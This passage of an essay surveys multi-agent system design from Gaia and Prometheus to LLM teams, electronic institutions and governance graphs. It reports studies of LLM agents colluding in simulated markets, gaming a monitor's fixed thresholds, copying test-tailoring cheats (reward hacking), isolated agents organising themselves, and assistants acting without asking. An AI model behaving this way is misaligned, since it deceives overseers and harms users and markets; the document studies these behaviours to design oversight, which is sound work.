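Liveness     (Fill . InformWorkers . CheckStock . AwaitEmpty)^ω
Safety       coffeeStock > 0
```

A protocol is a pattern of interaction with another role. `Fill`, for instance, involves the coffee machine. An activity is something the agent does without interacting with any other agent, such as `CheckStock`, which only compares the stock with a threshold. The 1999 version of Gaia listed all four steps as protocols, but Gaia soon gained a separate heading for activities, as Wooldridge and Ciancarini describe.

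Permissions define what information the role may read, change or create. This role can change the stock level but can only read whether the machine is full.

The liveness rule states what the agent must keep doing. The dots mean "followed by" and the ω means "repeat forever", so the agent fills the pot, tells the workers, checks the stock, waits until the pot is empty and starts again. Other symbols mark optional steps, alternatives and steps that run in parallel. The safety rule states what must always be true, in this case that the coffee stock never runs out.

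Writing the role down like this exposes a gap that would be much harder to notice in a running system. Filling the pot uses up coffee, and the safety rule requires the stock to stay above zero, but none of the four steps buys more. The designer has to add a protocol with a supplier or give the purchasing to another role.

Wooldridge and colleagues also applied the method to a real British Telecom process for preparing quotes to install customers' networks. The role in charge of a quote vets the customer and collects their requirements at the same time. If the customer wants a custom service, one role designs it while another checks that it is legal. Under the safety rules, a customer with bad credit gets no quote, and neither does anyone asking for an illegal service. The designers found six roles and combined two, the one that dealt with the customer and the one that managed the quote, into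 a single customer-service agent. They allowed for three to ten agents to vet customers.

An LLM agent's role prompt often contains little more than the description line of Gaia's role form. The rest of the form would still be useful, because the runtime can enforce some parts of it rather than leaving them to the model. It can implement permissions by withholding tools, and it can test a rule like "no quote for bad credit" before any quote goes out.

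### A bookstore in Prometheus

*Prometheus*, by Padgham and Winikoff, describes a design process that starts earlier than Gaia's and ends later, from the system's purpose to the plans inside each agent. They developed it with Agent Oriented Software, the company behind the JACK platform, for students and industry programmers who had never built an agent. Their example is an online bookstore.

In the first phase, system specification, the designer lists the system's inputs and outputs. Customers visit the site, choose books, place orders and send email. The system can make bank transactions, send email and order deliveries. The designer then breaks the store's work into narrow functions. One of these, the welcomer, greets customers when they log in. The designer notes that it reads customer information and special offers, and both reads and writes the record of past interactions. The designer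 also writes scenarios, such as a customer buying a book, and labels each step with the function that performs it.

In the second phase, architectural design, the designer decides which agents should exist. The designer draws up a table of all the functions and the data each one reads and writes. Functions that use the same data or interact a lot probably belong in the same agent, while functions that are unrelated or must run on different machines probably belong in separate ones.

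In the bookstore, this puts five functions into one shop assistant agent: managing the visit, welcoming the customer, answering queries, offering help and maintaining the customer database. If each were a separate agent, all five would need current information about the same customer and would have to exchange messages or take turns changing a shared record. A single agent can keep the record itself. The system starts one shop assistant for each customer who arrives. The other agents are a cashier, a warehouse manager and a customer relations agent.

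Padgham and Winikoff suggest two quick tests of a grouping. The designer should be able to name the agent without using "and", as with "shop assistant". A map of which agents communicate should also have few lines, since a design in which every agent talks to every other would be hard to change.

The designer then turns the scenarios into message diagrams and the diagrams into full protocols. A scenario for buying a book might show the bank approving the customer's card, but the protocol must also cover the bank rejecting it.

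In the third phase, detailed design, the designer works out the internals of each agent. The warehouse manager gets separate modules for tracking stock, ordering books and arranging deliveries, and each module contains plans like those in PRS. For each event, the designer records whether some plan will always apply and whether more than one could. This catches some gaps before the agent runs.

Many of these documents repeat information from earlier ones, so software can compare them. If the welcomer changes the customer's record but the shop assistant's description doesn't mention it, one of the two documents is wrong. A support tool drew the diagrams and generated the outline of a JACK program from them.

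Padgham and Winikoff report that a third-year university class used Prometheus to design and build working systems. A second-year student, given deliberately limited help, also used it to build agents for a simulated manufacturing cell. These cases show that beginners could follow the method, but without a comparison group they don't show how much it improved the designs.

There were many other methodologies. The one from the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute started with roles, then moved to goals, plans, and finally the beliefs those plans needed, which suited programmers using PRS. Cassiopeia worked from the bottom up, starting with the elementary behaviours a task required, and its creators used it to design a robot soccer team. Agent UML adapted a diagram language that most software engineers already knew. More recent work has borrowed from agile development. Winikoff gives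 an example of a one-sentence "system story" in which a drone's goal is to explore its assigned area so that it can find victims.

### The pitfalls of 1998

Some of the same researchers had already seen projects go wrong without a method. *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, published by Wooldridge and Jennings in 1998, lists 24 mistakes that agent developers kept making. They admitted that their evidence looked anecdotal, since it came from their own decade of building such systems. But several of the mistakes are specific enough to look for in today's LLM agents.

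One was having too many agents. Even a small group can behave in ways that are hard to predict, and Wooldridge and Jennings thought that with more than about ten, the dynamics could become too complex to manage. The number of possible channels between *n* agents is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2,

which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. The fewest that can connect them all is *n* − 1. They therefore recommended few channels and simple exchanges, such as a request followed by a reply. They considered central control by a coordinating agent often impossible and usually undesirable.

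Another mistake was to use agents where ordinary code would do. Wooldridge and Jennings described designs in which even addition and subtraction had their own agents, so that the work of managing agents and passing messages outweighed any benefit. They advised choosing a conventional program when it seemed likely to work as well as an agent, because engineers would understand it better.

Developers also forgot they were writing software. Building agents felt like an experiment, so teams worked on architectures and cooperation protocols while neglecting requirements, design and testing. Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that such projects floundered for reasons that had nothing to do with agents. A related error was to test all the agents on one computer and assume the results would hold when the agents ran on many computers.

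The list also warns against using too few agents, since one agent that does everything is hard to understand and can't work on several things at once. It doesn't give designers a way to calculate the right number.

### The software companies of 2023

The first popular LLM teams, ChatDev and MetaGPT, both from 2023, took the idea of an organisation literally and simulated a software company. In ChatDev, copies of a model played roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and discussed the work with each other through design, coding and testing. MetaGPT had a product manager, an architect and engineers who passed each other structured documents, following a standard procedure like one a human firm might use.

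These roles look like Gaia's, but a Gaia designer derives roles from the work to be done, whereas ChatDev and MetaGPT copied the job titles of a human company. People divide up software development partly because few of them are expert in everything and nobody can do all the work alone. Copies of the same model playing the tester and the programmer have the same knowledge, but separate roles can still help by giving each copy a fresh context and a narrower task.

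Each role in the teams also mostly waited for the previous one to finish. Wooldridge and Jennings had called this an obvious sign of poor multi-agent design, because it loses the benefit of parallel work. Both systems were influential demonstrations, but their models were far weaker than today's, and builders now rarely need an agent playing an executive to get a working program.

### How LLM teams fail

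Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined what went wrong in systems like these in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* In an early version of the study, expert annotators went through the records of 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks, as *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes. From these they identified fourteen kinds of failure. The later version covered 1,642 records from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, and used a language model to label them, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The failures fell into three groups:

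| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent ignores its task or role, repeats finished steps, or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent ignores another's input, drifts off the task, or fails to ask for missing details |
| Verification | 24% | The team stops early, skips a check, or checks the wrong thing |

The most common single failure was repeating a step, at about 16%. A lone agent can also repeat itself or fail to recognise that it has finished, so the largest group of failures is not mainly about teamwork. For these failures, Gaia would have contributed a liveness rule with a defined end, and for verification, a condition that the finished work has to meet.

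Cemri and colleagues gave the agents clearer roles and changed how they worked together, but found this insufficient. They also argued that better models would not be enough, comparing the agents to an organisation of sophisticated people that can "fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). That was a reasonable conclusion from models of 2025 and earlier, though the records couldn't show what difference stronger models would make.

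The percentages also describe only failures, so they don't show how often a single agent would have succeeded at the same tasks. Measuring that requires a controlled comparison.

### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) reports such a comparison. It tested a single agent against four kinds of team: agents that worked without communicating, agents that reported to a coordinator, agents that talked to each other as equals, and agents that had a coordinator but could also talk to each other directly. The experiment used three families of models and four sets of tasks, for 180 configurations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same token budget, so that a team would not win simply by doing more computation.

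The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.9% better with a coordinator |
| Web browsing | 9.2% better with equals, 0.2% better with a coordinator |
| Planning in strict sequence | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team |

Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can research in parallel. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before, so dividing it among agents mostly adds messages, which use tokens that a single agent would have spent on the problem.

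Kim and colleagues also found that agents working without communicating amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because nothing caught a mistake before it reached the final result. With a coordinator, the factor was 4.4. At least for teams working for one owner, this is evidence against Wooldridge and Jennings's view that central control is usually undesirable.

Extra agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. Better models should therefore make teams less useful on any given task. But builders also give better models harder jobs, some of which are too big for one context window, so the threshold doesn't mean that teams will disappear.

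The statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from these results correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of configurations that weren't used to build it. But it explained only about half of the variation in performance, and the fixed token budget doesn't match every real situation. A company that needs an answer by tomorrow may pay for ten times the computation. Voting is also a separate case, because each agent can attempt the whole problem and the majority can outvote a mistake. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which five agents voting this way reached 89% on a set of short programming problems.

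### Cognition and Anthropic disagree

In the same week of June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite conclusions about multi-agent systems. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wrote a post titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Anthropic described how it built a multi-agent system for research, and reported gains from the design.

Yan's objection was that agents lose information when they divide up a task. In a later session, recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he compared this to a game of telephone. In his example, one subagent builds the background for a copy of Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. Each makes dozens of small decisions about style and movement that nobody wrote down, so the main agent has to combine pieces that are based on misunderstandings and don't fit together. Yan recommended giving agents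 the full record of earlier work rather than a summary, and in most cases using a single agent.

In Anthropic's system, a lead agent sent subagents to search for different things at the same time, then combined their findings. If two subagents read about the same company, they waste some effort, but neither spoils the other's work.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* pointed out that the two posts were largely compatible, because tasks that mainly involve reading are easier to divide than those that involve writing. Padgham and Winikoff had used a similar rule for the bookstore. They put functions that shared data in the same agent, and warned that several agents writing to the same data would need much more careful synchronization. The Flappy Bird subagents were in effect writing to one shared design without a record of it.

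Cognition has since softened its position on the number of agents. Ten months after the original post, Yan described three designs that worked in practice, according to gu-log's *context-engineering*, a blog summary. In one, a second agent with a clean context reviews the first agent's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. In all three designs, only one agent at a time makes changes, as Cognition had originally recommended, while the others contribute advice.

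Anthropic's view also became more specific in August 2026, when its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported that agents cooperate efficiently if one can treat another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. These findings support Wooldridge and Jennings's preference for simple requests and replies.

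### From sixteen agents to a thousand

Agents can write code in parallel if something keeps their work separate and checks it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

The team did well while it had many separate tests to pass, since each agent could work on a different one. It got stuck on the kernel, which was one enormous test. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. The sixteen agents were useful there only after Carlini found a way to divide the work. He had an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent found different bugs in the remainder.

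Anthropic then tried a much larger team on mathematics. In September 2026 it published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in 11 days by dozens of agents directed by a researcher. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which of those were ready to prove.

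*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported in November that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the September team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to divide up the work and the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Otherwise, the agents organised themselves. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each wrote in its own copy of the project and submitted proofs to a common version, where a grader checked them.

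A thousand agents is a hundred times Wooldridge and Jennings's limit, so the number was a poor guide, though their reasoning was better. The agents didn't need half a million private channels, because they coordinated mainly through the database and the shared files. An agent could also rely on a checked proof without knowing who wrote it or how.

The run also repeated an old engineering problem. When Martin and colleagues ran teams on a single shared machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The researchers solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine, so the agents then needed the database to share their work.

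Stronger models clearly overcame part of the coordination problem. The September agents needed a specialised platform to track the project, whereas the newer model needed only a general-purpose database. This only partly weakens Cemri and colleagues' claim that better models would not be enough, because mathematics removes much of the difficulty. The proof checker determines whether a step is correct, which prevents most verification failures. The team also started with 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project, so the work was already partly divided, and the improvement in speed isn't due to team size alone.

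Most software projects have no checker that can tell whether the result is what the customer wanted, and for them the effect of team size is less clear. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied either how agents communicate or how many there are, and seldom how the two together affect performance. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, which Wooldridge and Jennings also took as their starting point.

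### Whether builders now have a methodology

The advice LLM companies give builders repeats some of the 1998 list. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) summarises a 2024 guide in which Anthropic advises developers to check first whether a single call to the model is enough. If the job has several known steps, ordinary code should run them in a fixed order. Developers should let the model choose its own steps only when the next one depends on what it has found so far.

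This is almost exactly Wooldridge and Jennings's advice to prefer the conventional program. The temptation to use an agent instead is probably greater now, because one sentence can create an agent that adds up receipts, whereas in 1998 a programmer had to build it. A few lines of code would do the sum faster and get it right every time, so the agent is a poor design even if a stronger model makes it less likely to fail.

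Builders have also had to relearn that agents are software, and that some of their problems are standard in large distributed systems and have standard solutions. Ge and colleagues report that users of Anthropic's research system complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the agents were writing poor queries, choosing bad sources or running into broken tools until they added tracing, which records each run in detail. Updates were also difficult, because a new version could arrive while agents were halfway through a job. The team kept the old version running beside the new one and moved users over gradually.

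Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering LLM agents and sorted them by stage of development. Testing had the largest share of the papers and requirements the smallest. The projects of the 1990s neglected testing. The field no longer does, but it still pays little attention to establishing what a system should do and must never do. Most of the evidence came from controlled evaluations, with less from real engineering projects or systems in long-term use.

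Ge and colleagues also compared the development guides of Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain. In all three, the developer starts from a use case, builds an agent for it, and improves the agent by testing it and watching how it performs. This is a methodology of a kind, iterative like Prometheus, and it suits a component whose behaviour nobody can fully predict from its description. But the guides contain much less on how to turn a goal into requirements, or how to decide from those requirements which agents to build. Gaia would not fill the first gap, because it took the requirements as given. Prometheus covers both, at least in outline. Winikoff still counts methodological guidance among the main challenges of building agents with LLMs.

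A builder today could leave out much of what the old methods required. The thousand agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had no library of plans and no liveness rule for which steps to repeat. Their developers did specify what each agent could reach, who assigned the work, and what counted as a finished proof. The first two correspond to Gaia's permissions and roles. A better model doesn't remove the need for any of the three, because they express what the owner wants and will allow. Prometheus's table of which functions write to which data is also worth the hour it takes to draw, because it would have shown that the bird and the background in Yan's example belonged together.

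Neither Gaia nor most LLM teams deal with agents whose owners want different things. Wooldridge and colleagues excluded real conflict from Gaia, although they thought open systems, where agents may not share goals, were perhaps the most important use for agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures in such systems with those Cemri and colleagues catalogued. Some of the old failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures are new because they require agents with separate owners and private information. An agent can be loyal to one person by doing what counts as a failure for another, and dividing roles within a single team won't settle which person should get their way.

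## Electronic institutions and rules for agents that do not trust one another

When agents belong to different owners, no single designer can give them roles and expect them to cooperate. Each owner keeps its agent's code private and wants the best deal for itself. People who don't trust one another have long traded through auction houses, where staff enforce rules that everyone knows in advance. In the 1990s, researchers at an artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona built an auction house for software agents on the same principle. This grew into a general approach called electronic institutions, in which a shared system defines what each participant may say and do, and enforces those rules without access to the participants' internal workings.

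### The fish market at Blanes

The model was the fish market in Blanes, a fishing town on the Catalan coast. *Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1999), the book version of a doctoral thesis, describes its auctions. For each lot of fish, a clock showed a price that started high and fell. The first buyer to press the button on an infrared remote control stopped the clock and bought the lot at that price. If two buyers pressed at the same moment, the system declared a collision and offered the lot again at a 20% higher price.

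The market's electronic system applied the collision rule automatically, so nobody could negotiate away the price increase. Other rules depended on people. Sellers had to put fish of different quality into separate lots, but a seller could gain by hiding poor fish in a good box. Staff therefore inspected every box on arrival, the auctioneer could split a suspicious lot, and a cheated buyer could return one. Each successive check took more of the market's time and did more damage to the cheat's price and reputation. Some sellers also avoided tax and commission by selling outside the hall. The market had no mechanism against this and left it to the tax inspectors.

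### Scenes, roles and permitted moves

In the software version, called Fishmarket, a buyer or seller could be a person or a program. Fishmarket also had six staff roles, including the auctioneer and a buyer manager who looked after buyers' accounts. Every exchange between buyers and sellers went through the staff.

Noriega divided the market's business into scenes, each a conversation between particular roles in a particular place. Different agents can replay a scene by taking on the same roles. A buyer registers in one scene, opens a line of credit in another, then bids, and then settles the account. A graph connects the scenes and shows which must come before others. For example, a seller can't collect payment before registering goods.

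Each scene has its own protocol, which defines the messages that each role may send at each point. In a bidding round, the auctioneer offers a lot at its starting price and waits a fixed time. The next move depends on the response:

| Bids received | What the auctioneer does |
|---|---|
| None | Lowers the price by one step, or withdraws the lot if it has reached the seller's minimum |
| One | Asks the buyer manager to check the bidder's credit |
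| Two or more | Declares a collision and offers the lot again at a higher price |
| Repeated collisions, up to a set limit | Picks one of the colliding bidders at random and has its credit checked |

Noriega added the limit on collisions because two programs might value fish by the same formula. They would then bid at the same instant every time and could push the price up forever.

In this scene, a buyer can bid or stay silent, and it can enter or leave only between rounds. The system ignores any other message from the buyer and does not change the state of the conversation.

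### The governor

An agent written by a stranger might be badly made or hostile. Noriega proposed that each outside agent act through a governor, a program that belongs to the market and sits between the agent and the other participants. The governor passes on only the messages that the agent's role permits at that moment, and shows the agent only the information that the role entitles it to. It can also take a default action for an agent that misses a deadline. The idea generalised the remote control in Blanes, whose single button let a buyer do nothing except bid.

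The market could send a governor to the agent's computer, so the market didn't have to run strangers' code and the owner could keep the agent's strategy secret. Governors also made the market easier to verify, because the developers had to examine only the governor, whatever kind of agent was behind it, to show that no buyer could bid early, hold up a round or impersonate a rival.

The runtime of an LLM agent also stands between a decision-maker and the world, but it usually belongs to the agent's owner. An online shop cannot know what limits a customer's runtime sets, or whether the customer has switched them off. To enforce its own rules, the shop needs something like a governor that it runs itself.

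### ISLANDER, AMELI and MOISE+

Building a new auction house for each kind of market would have been slow, so the researchers generalised Fishmarket into two tools. With ISLANDER, a designer draws an institution's roles, scenes and protocols as diagrams. AMELI then runs the institution, mediating between the agents and applying sanctions when they break the rules. A designer could switch an auction from falling to rising prices by changing the specification, without changing the software that runs it.

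MOISE+, a model from the same period, describes an organisation of agents in three parts. The structural part lists the roles, how many agents may hold each one, and which roles have authority over others. The functional part breaks a shared goal into smaller goals and groups these into missions. The third part connects the first two by stating which roles must or may take on which missions. For the fish market, one piece of such a description might be:

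```
role:        seller admitter (exactly one agent)
mission:     register goods = {inspect the box, weigh it, tag it}
obligation:  the seller admitter must take on this mission
```

Gaia's role descriptions were mainly for the people designing a system. Agents can consult a MOISE+ description while they run, and software can use it to check whether they are meeting their obligations. But the seller admitter can still neglect the obligation above and weigh nothing, whereas a Fishmarket buyer couldn't get a forbidden message past its governor.

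### One credit rule, upheld two ways

The field calls it regimentation when a system makes violations impossible, and enforcement when the system leaves them possible but detects and penalizes them. Noriega's market used both for the rule that no buyer may bid more than their remaining credit.

Suppose a buyer with a limit of 500,000 pesetas has already spent 450,000, and the next lot would cost 60,000 at the clock's current price. In the hall at Blanes, the rule was regimented, meaning that the buyer's remote control didn't work for a bid of that size. The clock would run on, and a rival might take the lot for 55,000. The market ran no risk of a bad debt and nobody had to make a judgement, but the fisherman would then lose 5,000 pesetas that the first buyer might well have been able to pay. Blanes therefore let buyers ask the auctioneer for more credit on the spot. If the staff agreed, the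 auctioneer offered the lot again by voice. This got better prices for the fish, but it caused some delay and created a danger that staff would favour their friends.

The software enforced the rule instead. The same buyer's bid would go through and stop the clock. The buyer manager would then find the credit short and charge a fine, a fixed fraction of the price. If the fraction were a quarter, the buyer would lose 15,000 pesetas. The lot would then go up for sale again at a higher price. A buyer who couldn't pay the fine lost any remaining credit and was expelled from the market.

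In this version, the market needs to check credit only when a buyer is about to win. But everyone has to sit through the repeated round, and the market has to set a fine that deters abuse without ruining an honest buyer who has miscounted. A buyer who can afford the fines can keep interrupting the sale, though Noriega points out that this can't last because the fines use up the buyer's credit. The market still regimented the most important rule, since no buyer could take fish without enough credit to pay for them.

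Regimentation is often better where it is available, but it requires software that can recognise a violation before it happens. A bid above a limit is easy to recognise, but poor fish under a layer of good fish are much harder to detect, which is why the market needed inspectors and returns.

### Rules without an "or else"

The rules for an LLM agent are usually written in its prompt, which provides neither regimentation nor enforcement. The model can break these rules, and nothing will detect the violation unless someone has added a check to the runtime.

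*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, January 2026) is a proposal that builds on electronic institutions. It explains the gap with a grammar that the social scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for human institutions. A norm states who must do what, and under which conditions. A rule adds an "or else", a consequence for violating it, much as a debtor may face a penalty for breaking a social commitment. In these terms, a prompt contains only norms. Training may dispose the model to follow them, but the model may override them when they get in the way of its task.

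Their remedy is a governance graph, which software outside the model stores and applies. Its nodes are an agent's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined and suspended. Its arrows are the permitted changes of standing, including ways back to "active" for agents that improve. A public file, the manifest, sets out the rules behind the arrows. A program called the Oracle watches the agents' observable behaviour for violations, and another called the Controller applies the sanctions. One rule against collusion, slightly tidied, looks like this:

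```
who:        any firm in the market
must:       is obliged to
do what:    choose its quantities independently
condition:  the Oracle finds signs of collusion in public market data
or else:    standing changes from Active to Warning
```

This is mostly enforcement, because the Controller doesn't alter a firm's decisions. Suspension is regimentation, though, because it forces the firm's production to zero. The Controller is itself regimented, since it can make only the changes that the manifest declares. It records each change in a log that nobody can edit.

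For a sanction to deter a self-interested agent, it has to satisfy

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the probability of a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from it and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. If collusion brings a firm an extra $300 and the firm has a 50% chance of getting caught, the sanction has to cost it at least $600. Whoever writes the manifest therefore needs a fair idea of what cheating is worth, which is easier in a simulated market than in most workplaces.

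### Testing a governance graph

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in such a market. Two firms, each run by an LLM, sell the same two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and the more they make between them, the lower the price. Both can do better by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other. Earlier research had found that LLM agents drift into this arrangement without being told to collude and without exchanging messages.

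The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, a governance graph applied, and the firms received a notice each round about their standing and how to improve it. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated violations. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms had divided the market, compared with what ordinary competition would produce.

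| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had inconsistent effects. It helped with Grok-4 Fast but seems to have backfired with GPT-5 Mini, whose score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

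Most firms broke the rule before they changed course, so the graph didn't work by deterring them in advance. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction.

The table may also overstate how well the graph worked. The Oracle looked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers calculated the collusion score from the same two measures. A firm that learned to stay just inside the Oracle's thresholds would get a good score even if customers were no better off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit fixed thresholds in this way. The firms under the graph also received new guidance every round, while the others had at most one unchanging paragraph. No group received the notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The models were small ones from 2025, so the results don't establish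 that models never follow a rule in a prompt.

### How cheating spreads

Whether an agent follows a rule in its prompt can depend on what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade the agent to tailor its code to the tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

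Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it.

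When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. Among other models, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when the record held one accepted cheat, up from 9%, while gpt-5.6-terra did so 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so a rule in the prompt was enough for that model in this setting. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

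Rejecting the cheat helped much less than one might expect. When the record showed the same code marked "rejected", most agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

The cheating could also carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

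For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether anyone had accepted it. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

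### What a sanction teaches the other agents

In one of Vaid's experiments, the agents saw an accepted cheat followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat after reading that it had been punished.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may suggest that cheating is allowed, and it also shows how to cheat, since it is the only visible code that passes every test. A public sanction removes the permission but still shows the method. The fish market didn't have this problem because every buyer already knew how to press the button, so seeing someone fined for an unsupported bid taught them nothing useful about how to make one.

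Institutions for LLM agents may therefore have to hide the evidence of a violation from other agents. A permanent log helps auditors, but a team of coding agents that can read it will find working examples of every cheat it contains. The agents could instead receive a notice that describes the offence and the penalty without the code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from spreading, a test nobody had yet run.

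Timing also matters. When an honest agent's warning accompanied an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but when the system had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% did. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would regiment the acceptance label rather than the cheating. This would work only if the hidden tests included the right answer for the input that the visible test got wrong, since code that cheats on one input can be correct on all the others.

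These experiments don't show that sanctions fail to deter LLM agents. The agents read about someone else's punishment and had no particular reason to expect one themselves. In the simulated market, the firms lost their own money and changed their behaviour, though often only after several fines. Vaid also studied only programming tasks with a faulty test that an honest agent could not pass. Agents that can succeed honestly may be less inclined to copy.

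### Agents that interpret the rules

A conventional trading program does what its code specifies. If the market's protocol allows three messages, the program sends one of them, and if its programmer wrote it to maximise profit, a fine will change its calculations. An LLM agent interprets the rules from their text. It may find a reading that the designers never considered, or a way around the protocol, and a fine may not change its behaviour. This is a serious objection to borrowing institutions that researchers designed for programs with fixed code.

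Pierucci and colleagues reply that a governance graph doesn't depend on how an agent thinks. The Oracle checks only behaviour, so the same manifest can govern both hand-written programs and language models. The fish market's history partly supports them. Noriega designed governors for agents of unknown construction, including malicious ones, and the original market governed people, who interpret rules as freely as any language model.

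The reply is strongest for regimentation. If a governor blocks early bids, an agent gains nothing by arguing, however cleverly, that its bid wasn't really early. But this protection depends on how well the barrier holds. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that a large group of supposedly isolated agents had organised themselves.

The claim goes too far when applied to enforcement. A fine deters only an agent that wants to keep its money, yet Pierucci and colleagues write as though a large enough sanction makes compliance rational whatever the agent's dispositions. The firms in the experiment had instructions to maximise profit, but an agent trying to finish a task before its session ends may treat a fine as irrelevant, and suspension has little effect if its owner can register it again under another name. The Oracle's task was also easy, because it could calculate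 market shares from public numbers. A monitor that checks whether an agent has misled a customer has to interpret language, and it can make the same kinds of mistake as the agents it monitors.

Fishmarket partly addressed the problem of agents that do not respond to penalties by making their owners pay. Each buyer had to open a line of credit before bidding. The market deducted fines from this credit, and a buyer that was expelled lost what remained. The owner lost money and so had a reason to repair the program before sending it back.

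## Electric Elves, the office assistants that acted without asking

An agent can also harm its own user by carrying out an order badly. Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned in *The First Law of Robotics* that society would reject autonomous agents unless builders found a credible way to make them safe. Six years later, a research group in California gave its members software assistants that could cancel meetings and volunteer people for talks. An early version did both when it shouldn't have. Builders of LLM agents now face the same question of when an agent should act without asking, and some of their agents can delete a database in seconds.

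### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

Weld and Etzioni imagined a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which must put avoiding harm to people ahead of obeying them. They defined two kinds of constraint to turn part of this idea into something a planning program could use.

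A `dont-disturb` constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. This one protects files that have no backup:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

The condition requires anything called f to either have a copy on tape or still exist as a file. The agent may delete a file only if it has a copy on tape, because deleting it otherwise would make the condition false.

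The planner tests each action against the constraints before adding it to the plan. Suppose it is considering deleting `paper.tex`, which has no backup. It has four possible responses to a threat like this:

- Ignore the threat, if the harmful effect was already true at the start.
- Prevent the effect, if the action causes it only under certain conditions.
- Protect what is at risk, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
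- Refuse the action and look for another way to free space.

The file exists, and deleting it always removes it, so the planner has to make a backup or refuse. If the planner can't find a safe plan, the agent should refuse the user's request.

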